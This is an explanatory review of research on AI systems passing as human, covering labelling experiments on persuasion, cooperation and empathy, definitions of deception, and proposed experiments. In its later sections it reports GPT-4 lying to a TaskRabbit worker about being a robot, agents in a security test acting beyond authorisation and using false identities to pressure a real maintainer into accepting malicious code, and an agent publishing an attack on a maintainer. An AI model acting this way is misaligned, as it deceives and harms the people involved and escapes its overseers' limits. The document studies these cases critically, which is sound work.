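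In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI-written messages changed people's support for policies. They gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest learned nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points. The increase was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that chance could easily explain, and it was about the same with the AI label as with no label.

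Allowing for sampling error, the AI label could still have reduced the message's influence by as much as 2.9 points, or about three tenths. The comparison with unlabelled messages is also a weak test of concealment, because only 39% of those readers thought a person had written the message, while 31% thought AI had. And since AI wrote every message, the experiment doesn't show how labels affect messages written by people.

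In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label modelled on the disclosure that European law now requires. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points, the margin they had set in advance.

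But the label added almost no information. In every group, 98–99% of participants knew they had talked to a chatbot, and nearly 30% of those without a label remembered seeing one. The experiment shows that labeling a chatbot doesn't weaken its arguments when people already know what it is, but it didn't test what happens when people learn that a supposed person is a machine.

Another group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which stated the position it would defend and its method, and told it to hide its aim. Opinions in this group moved by only 6.3 points, so hiding its purpose accounted for about half of the chatbot's influence, although the researchers can't say which part of the disclosure mattered. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) similarly reports that people who had reason to see a chatbot as biased were less likely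 to call it persuasive. A human campaigner could presumably also gain by hiding her aims, so this advantage doesn't depend on passing as human.

Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because readers can check an argument's reasoning without knowing who wrote it, but a photograph is supposed to be evidence that something happened, and they lose that evidence when they learn that software made it.

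### A chatbot presented as a person

Two experiments on debunking chatbots come closer to testing the influence of a machine whose identity is hidden, and their results conflict. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about ten points for conspiracy theories and five for other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two labels.

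However, an expert is not necessarily human. In their closing comments, 45% of the "expert" group wrote as if they had talked to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues also cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections were more persuasive when readers thought they came from a human expert.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would make the chatbot more persuasive, partly because people might feel less judged by a machine. Instead, compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points with the AI label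 and 13.8 with the human one. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral.

The researchers calculated the 5.9-point difference after excluding 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of the human-label group, judging by the published statistics. Including them would reduce the difference to about 1.7 points if they had not changed their minds at all, or to about 4 if they had responded like the AI-label group. The published figure therefore estimates the benefit of successfully passing as human, while the smaller ones estimate the benefit of trying to pass when some people are not convinced.

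Ballot and colleagues suggest that health matters more to people personally than most conspiracy theories do, and that people have become warier of language models. Either could explain why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues, but so could the more convincing human labels.

### Machines against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a machine can persuade without seeming especially human. In four experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The researchers did not tell participants whether a partner was human or AI. They also did not ask participants which they thought it was, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected later ones.

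The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had prepared their subjects and could earn cash bonuses. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI produced 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Many participants could presumably tell from the speed that they were talking to a machine.

In one condition, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Participants rated it 7.5 points higher for human-likeness, but its influence on their opinions fell by 4.2 points, leaving it only as persuasive as debaters who had received about eight hours of extra coaching. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, so any advantage from seeming more human was too small to make up for the lost information.

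This is still indirect evidence about concealment. Hackenburg and colleagues compared human and machine authors, but they did not tell any group that its partner was an AI, and speed, length and number of claims all changed together.

The same is true of their experiment with money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. People might give less to an AI that has told them it is one, but this experiment can't show whether they do. The stakes were also small, and the researchers found no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers when they offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later.

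### Cooperation and feeling heard

Cooperation depends less on arguments than on what people expect from their partner, so the partner's identity could matter more. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested this by pairing people with a human or a machine and telling them it was one or the other, in all four combinations. The pairs played a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by exploiting the other.

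The researchers recruited 698 people to play at least 50 rounds with a person or a bot, and truthfully told about half of them which it was. The bot used S++, a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation and punished prolonged defection. Participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined during the game.

Believing that their partner was a bot reduced participants' cooperation by about ten percentage points. A bot that passed as human did better than an actual human, but it lost this advantage when participants knew it was a bot. People also cooperated less with humans they took for bots, so the way bots played can't fully explain the drop. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better when they treat the bot like a human, but this advice had no effect.

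Part of the ten-point gap may come from how the bot, S++, responded to defection. S++ lowers its expectations when a partner defects, and then becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation. Since participants defected more against labelled bots, those bots gradually came to behave differently from the hidden ones. But this doesn't explain how the gap began, because participants already cooperated less with supposed bots in the second and third rounds, even after the researchers accounted for the partner's earlier moves.

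Identity also matters when people want sympathy. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment that compared human and AI replies under true and false labels. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed that an AI had answered. With truthful labels, these effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by both. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes a similar study in which AI wrote every reply. Participants found the replies more empathetic when they were labelled as human, but less so if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them.

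These results suggest that concealment may have helped the hidden AI partner in the romance-scam experiment win trust over a week. Neither that experiment nor the study of hidden teammates could test this, because neither included a partner labelled as AI.

### Awards on Reddit

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Oda, Makovi and colleagues gave Reddit users awards from accounts that looked human or were obviously bots (*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, 2026). The same automated procedure ran both kinds of account, so the experiment compares machines presented as human with machines presented as bots.

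An award is a badge displayed below a post or comment. Each one cost the researchers a dollar, but most recipients could not exchange it for money. Only the recipient could see the sender and the accompanying short message. The message began with "Hi, Reddit stranger" or "I'm a bot, beep boop", and then either praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity or said that the post had won a lottery.

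Combining the two kinds of account with the four reasons made eight groups, and a ninth group received no award. Each group had 263 to 275 users, 2,442 in total. The researchers chose recent contributions by fairly inexperienced users in 12 large communities for advice or general knowledge, and excluded sensitive subjects. They compared each user's activity in the 12 hours after the award with that in the week before.

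Recipients were significantly more likely to reply privately to an apparent human than to a bot, usually to thank the sender. They also replied to the apparent human less often when the message was about a lottery win than when it praised their logic or morals. Many recipients had evidently noticed both who sent the message and the reason it gave.

The awards had little effect on what recipients did next. No award significantly increased the number or length of their contributions. Users who received a lottery award from a bot then contributed less often than the control group (P = 0.027) and wrote fewer words (P = 0.009). Among those who wrote enough to measure, tone also became less positive (P = 0.037). When an apparent human praised users' morals, their later contributions received more votes (P = 0.048).

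Oda and colleagues had planned to correct these P values for the large number of comparisons, but reported them uncorrected because the results were so surprising. They acknowledge that the increase in votes disappears under stricter tests. The bot's negative effect is also uncertain. The number of words alone was tested in eight comparisons between an award and no award, so under the planned correction the smallest P value would have to be below about 0.006, and it was 0.009.

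Showing that the bot label caused the drop in activity would also require comparing the bot's lottery award with the same award from an apparent human. Oda and colleagues report no significant difference in how much these two groups of recipients wrote, so the drop may simply reflect a dislike of arbitrary awards.

The researchers conclude that Reddit users may resist simple manipulation, but not necessarily more sophisticated schemes that simulate human conversation. One reason for caution is that, in the private replies, users who thought the sender was a person were more willing to start a conversation. The researchers had considered having GPT-4 write a public comment to accompany each award, but dropped the idea because it was extremely difficult to get varied, specific comments that readers would believe came from a person.

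Oda and colleagues also warn that nine groups may have been too many for their sample. An earlier Reddit experiment, with groups about three times as large, did find that awards encouraged users to contribute more, but those awards were anonymous and Reddit has since changed its award system. Oda and colleagues decided against collecting more data. They thought continuing would be ethically problematic because users had not consented to the experiment and did not seem to benefit from it.

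### Where concealment matters

The table compares the same machine when people think it is human and when they know, or believe, that it is a machine.

| Outcome | Study | Gain from passing as human |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on policy | Gallegos and colleagues | 1.0 point, not significant |
| Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | Boissin and colleagues | No significant difference |
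| COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Ballot and colleagues | 5.9 points, less if doubters count |
| Cooperation in a game | Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | About 10 percentage points |
| Private replies to an award | Oda and colleagues | More replies |
| Activity after an award | Oda and colleagues | No reliable difference |
| Donations | Hackenburg and colleagues | Unknown, no labelled group |

Hiding that a partner is a machine seems to matter more when people respond to the partner, by cooperating or saying thank you, than when they respond to an argument. The COVID-19 result fits this pattern less well, but participants in that experiment thought the supposed human was more neutral, and that opinion may have affected how they received the argument.

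Even for arguments, the label studies may understate how much machines gain on a forum by passing as human. The studies mostly used factual arguments, which can still persuade when labeled as AI-written. Many of the Zurich team's machine comments relied on invented identities, and a phrase like "as a trauma survivor" makes no sense under an AI label. Gallegos and colleagues also expect a label to weaken messages more when they sound more human.

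A label could also stop people from reading the message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to chat for at least two rounds, and they acknowledge that people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot. Forum users can skip a labelled comment, and moderators can remove it. If a label halved the number of readers without changing the message's effect on those who remained, it would halve the machine's total influence. An experiment that requires everyone to read the message would not measure this loss.

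No field study of persuasion has yet varied both who wrote a message and whether it was presented as coming from a person or a machine. Oda and colleagues varied the label, but their messages were one-line notes and none came from a person. The Zurich team posted real arguments but never labelled them. With the consent of a forum's members, researchers could randomly assign each post a reply written by a person or a machine, from an account presented as either. They would have to forbid invented identities so that the same reply could appear under both labels. They would also have to record how many people opened each reply.

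If hidden machine replies earned deltas on 17% of posts and labelled ones on 12%, an experiment comparing them would need about 770 posts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be larger than the Zurich team's entire analysed sample.

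## Who is deceiving when the machine follows instructions

People asked for most of the false identities in these experiments. Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to convince interrogators that it was human, and the producers of *The Circle* asked a chatbot to invent a contestant. When someone believes she is talking to a person, the machine may have deceived her, or people may have used the machine to deceive her. Which description fits depends on what counts as deception and on which decisions were made by people and which by the machine.

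### Three definitions of deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to reach some outcome other than the truth. By this definition, a machine can deceive without having beliefs or goals of its own, as long as its behaviour regularly produces false beliefs and serves whatever its training or task rewards. They chose this definition because philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, while the harm to the person misled is the same either way. They exclude accidental errors, such as a chatbot's mistaken facts. They also exclude deepfakes, because the software that makes a fake video isn't itself manipulating anybody.

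*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which the deceiver must intentionally cause another's decision, the other must hold a false belief, and the deceiver must not share that belief. Researchers can test for intention by asking whether the deceiver would be just as willing to act differently if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. If so, it was acting to bring that outcome about. They can apply this test to a machine's behaviour without knowing whether it has a mind.

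*AI Deception* (2025), a survey with the same short title as the first paper, also requires that the deceiver aim to benefit, defining deception as inducing false beliefs to secure "self-beneficial outcomes".

These definitions differ on whether a language model deceives when researchers have told it to pass as human. Under the first, the model deceives its judges, even though the researchers ordered the lie and the judges expected one. Park and colleagues also count bluffs by the poker program Pluribus as deception, although poker players expect bluffing. ELIZA fooled some interrogators but probably falls outside their definition, because nobody trained its fixed script to mislead anyone.

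Under the stricter definition, whether the model is deceiving remains an open question until someone tests it. Researchers could tell the model in half the games that the interrogator has already picked it as the human and can't change her verdict. If the model then dropped its invented job and home town, it had been using them to win the verdict. If it kept them, it may have been playing the character in its instructions. Jones and Bergen's experiments had no such condition, so their results fit both explanations.

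Under the third definition, the model does not seem to be deceiving anyone, because the researchers, rather than the model, benefit when it passes. The model would be deceiving only if completing an assigned task benefits it.

On another view, language models play roles and never really believe what they write. Park and colleagues reply that a model can still adopt a deceptive role, and sometimes does so unexpectedly. In a Turing test, however, the role is expected because the researchers assigned it.

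### How much the model decides for itself

The cases can be arranged by how much of the deception people left to the machine.

| What people decide | What the machine decides | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The false identity | The wording of its messages, at most | Facebook socialbots used profiles that researchers had made; the romance-scam model played an invented character and followed a plan |
| That it must pass as human | The details of the disguise | GPT-4.5 without a persona had to convince interrogators; ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own persona prompt; the chatbot on *The Circle* invented Max's profile |
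| Some other goal | Whether to lie at all | GPT-4 told a hired worker that it was not a robot; an agent used false identities to get its code approved |

GPT-4.5 with a persona belongs between the first two rows, because Jones and Bergen chose the character and the model made up the details of its life. Their contribution mattered, since adding the persona raised the model's win rate from 36% to 73%. The identities that machines adopted on r/ChangeMyView belong in the second or third row, depending on whether the prompts asked for them.

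In the first two rows, people told the machine to lie. A Turing test therefore measures how well a model can pretend to be human, but gives no evidence of how inclined it is to do so. A model could impersonate a human very well when instructed and otherwise always admit what it is. Another could lie readily but badly, and its low win rate would make it look harmless.

Evidence that a machine is inclined to deceive has to come from the third row. One early example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayal. Meta had tried to train it to be honest. After CICERO was down for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. But people who play online give such excuses too, and Park and colleagues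 also warn that language models repeat falsehoods from the human text they imitate. The lie may have been an imitation of a typical excuse, unrelated to winning.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known example is an exchange between GPT-4 and a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. OpenAI published part of the exchange in March 2023 in a safety document called the GPT-4 System Card. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Boing Boing (2023) concluded that GPT-4 "can make excuses if it wants to accomplish a certain task".

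ARC Evals later released a fuller transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much people contributed. The evaluators told the model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. Its task was to hire a person to open an account with a puzzle-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a debit card and the false name Mary Brown. A researcher carried out its browsing commands by hand and described each page to it in text.

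The worker opened the account without asking who the customer was. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced this idea with a reasoning step pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model went back to him, and he solved one puzzle. The website then set a second, and when the model returned to the chat for help, the worker asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote to itself, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", invented the impairment and sent him the puzzle. He solved it, but too late for the website to accept the answer, and the researcher ended the run.

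*Modern-day Ghost Stories* repeats the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's criticism that the model had massive human support. This is correct, and popular versions of the story usually leave it out. The essay also claims that the evaluators directed the model to log in, but in the transcript the model itself decided to check the account, and the researcher's hint came afterwards. The worker would probably never have asked his question without that hint, but the hint didn't mention lying. Both the decision to conceal and the excuse came from the model.

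The worker had already been talking to "Mary" by then, so people had deceived him before the model did. The model may have taken the false name as a sign that it was supposed to pass as human. ARC Evals withheld the wording of the opening prompt, so readers can't rule out that the prompt encouraged secrecy in some other way.

The model's note to itself is the best evidence of intention in the episode, but a language model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer. One lie also doesn't show the systematic pattern that Park and colleagues' definition requires, although they use the episode as an example. ARC Evals allowed the human help in order to explore abilities slightly beyond those of the models of the time, so the run can't show how often GPT-4 would lie without such help.

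### False identities during a British security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a more serious case in August 2026. It had given a simulated security challenge to *agents*, language models that can take a series of actions on a computer by themselves. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a real maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

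| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Some of the 19 actions did not involve deceiving anyone, and most belonged to one agent's continuing effort. The runs were also not fully independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. For these reasons, the count of 9 in 43 runs (21%) does not show how often Mythos 5 deceives people.

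This is still much better evidence of an inclination to deceive than the TaskRabbit episode. AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone, and its report doesn't describe a researcher supplying a false name or rewriting the agents' reasoning. The agents' goal was to solve the challenge, and one of them chose to use false identities as a means to that goal.

AISI acknowledges that its own design made such behaviour more likely. It had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In several runs, an error in the task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

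The main uncertainty is whether the agent knew that the maintainer was real. AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. If the agent took everything for a simulation, it may have been doing something closer to bluffing in a game, even though a real person received its messages. The definitions of Park and colleagues and of *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* also both require somebody to hold a false belief, so the attempt would not count as deception under either if the maintainer saw through the identities. A failed attempt is still as relevant as a successful one for judging a model's inclination to deceive.

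The account also comes from the organisation that ran the test. AISI planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals, but was still settling the review's scope when it published the account. It declined interview requests from Scientific American.

### The people behind Moltbook

The opposite mistake is to credit machines with something people did. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, accounts were discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Many observers took these posts as a sign of what machines do when left to themselves.

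The security company Wiz soon found that outsiders could access Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was a machine, and people could post under an agent's name. Until the site fixed the flaw, outsiders could also rewrite existing posts.

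Some researchers did not take this into account. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having "no human users in the interaction loop", whereas *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that verification was weak or absent and interprets its data cautiously. But Wiz's figures on who owned the accounts don't establish who wrote the posts, because one owner could set up 88 agents and never touch them again.

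Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from posts their owners prompted. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, while prompts from its owner will make the gaps between posts less regular. Li measured this regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1, and gaps of 0.1, 0.4 and 11.5 hours give more than 1.

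Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classifies the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as influenced by humans. The rest fell between. He also traced six themes that had attracted attention, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

Timing is indirect evidence, and Li's other checks gave it mixed support. He found no association between an account's timing and either its use of promotional language or its owner's characteristics. But when he grouped the posts by meaning, groups that came mostly from irregular accounts scored lower for naturalness than groups that leaned towards regular ones (2.8 against 4.1 on a five-point scale). His main support comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours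 after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that accounts under close human control came back first, but elsewhere in the paper he writes that the autonomous agents resumed before the human operators did.

The shutdown may also have distorted the scores. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, and the shutdown stretches one of its 20 gaps to 44 hours. The average gap becomes 6 hours and the standard deviation about 8.7, so its score is about 1.45. Unless Li removed the shutdown from the calculation, a perfectly regular agent could be classified as influenced by humans. The 54.8% figure and the finding about where the themes began are therefore uncertain.

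Even a correct classification would not settle who wrote a post, because an owner can tell her agent to post about consciousness and let the model choose the words. People also influenced agents that nobody was prompting. Owners could give them a personality in a settings file, and Moltbook's instructions suggested topics. Many agents wrote fondly about "my human", a phrase that Li found in those instructions.

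### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, a single agent caused a similar dispute. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the free charting library matplotlib, rejected a small code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The account complained of discrimination against AI agents and did not try to pass as human, so the doubt was about whether an agent had really decided to write the attack.

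The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later, and Shambaugh published the statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment in letting an agent contribute to scientific software, and claimed to have sent mostly short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", which is probably missing a "not".

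The agent's personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and not to be an asshole. The agent was allowed to edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. People may therefore have written the character that led to the attack, or the agent may have developed it from a milder one.

Shambaugh puts the probability that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human only pretended to be an agent at 5%. His evidence is strongest against the last possibility. The account was active for 59 hours without a break, produced long posts faster than a person could and wrote in a style typical of language models. (He also cites Li's study as showing that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, but Li's figure is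 the share of accounts with irregular timing.)

None of this shows who decided on the attack, since a model's text looks the same whether or not somebody asked for it. The case for 75% over 20% depends largely on the account of an unidentified operator who had good reason to play down their part. Shambaugh had no logs beyond the public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no company saw everything the agent did, and nobody has established which model wrote the post. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator then deleted the machines the agent ran on.

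### Records and comparisons that would settle it

Each of these cases lacks some record that an outsider would need before crediting a deception to the model:

- the full text of every prompt and personality file, with the date and author of each change, which ARC Evals withheld in part and Rathbun's operator could not reconstruct
- every human message to the model and every edit of its output, as in the TaskRabbit transcript, together with any drafts that people or other software rejected
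- the name and version of the model behind each message
- a copy of the log that the operator can't alter, held for example by the company that runs the model

Selecting among drafts can make a rare lie common in published replies. The Zurich team's software generated 16 replies for each Reddit post and published one. If a model invented an identity in one of the 16 drafts for each post, and the judging model always selected that draft, every published reply would contain an invented identity.

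Complete logs would show only what happened in one run. To learn what the model would have done under other instructions, researchers would have to repeat the task. They could give a model an errand like the one on TaskRabbit, with a helper who knows about the experiment and always asks at the same point whether the customer is a robot. In half the runs, the prompt would give the model a false human name. Within each half, some prompts would say nothing about honesty and others would require a truthful answer to the helper's question.

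If the model denied being a robot only when it had a false name, it would probably be doing what it inferred people wanted. It would be much harder to blame the instructions if the model denied it without a false name, and harder still if the denial broke an explicit rule. In further runs, researchers could include in the prompt that the helper will finish the job whatever the model answers. If the denials then stopped, the model would also have met the strict definition's test of intention.

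Every run would have to start from a clean copy, so that one agent couldn't build on another's work, as agents did at AISI. The researchers would also need many runs for each set of instructions, because even 60 runs without a lie would show only that the true rate of lying is probably below 5%.
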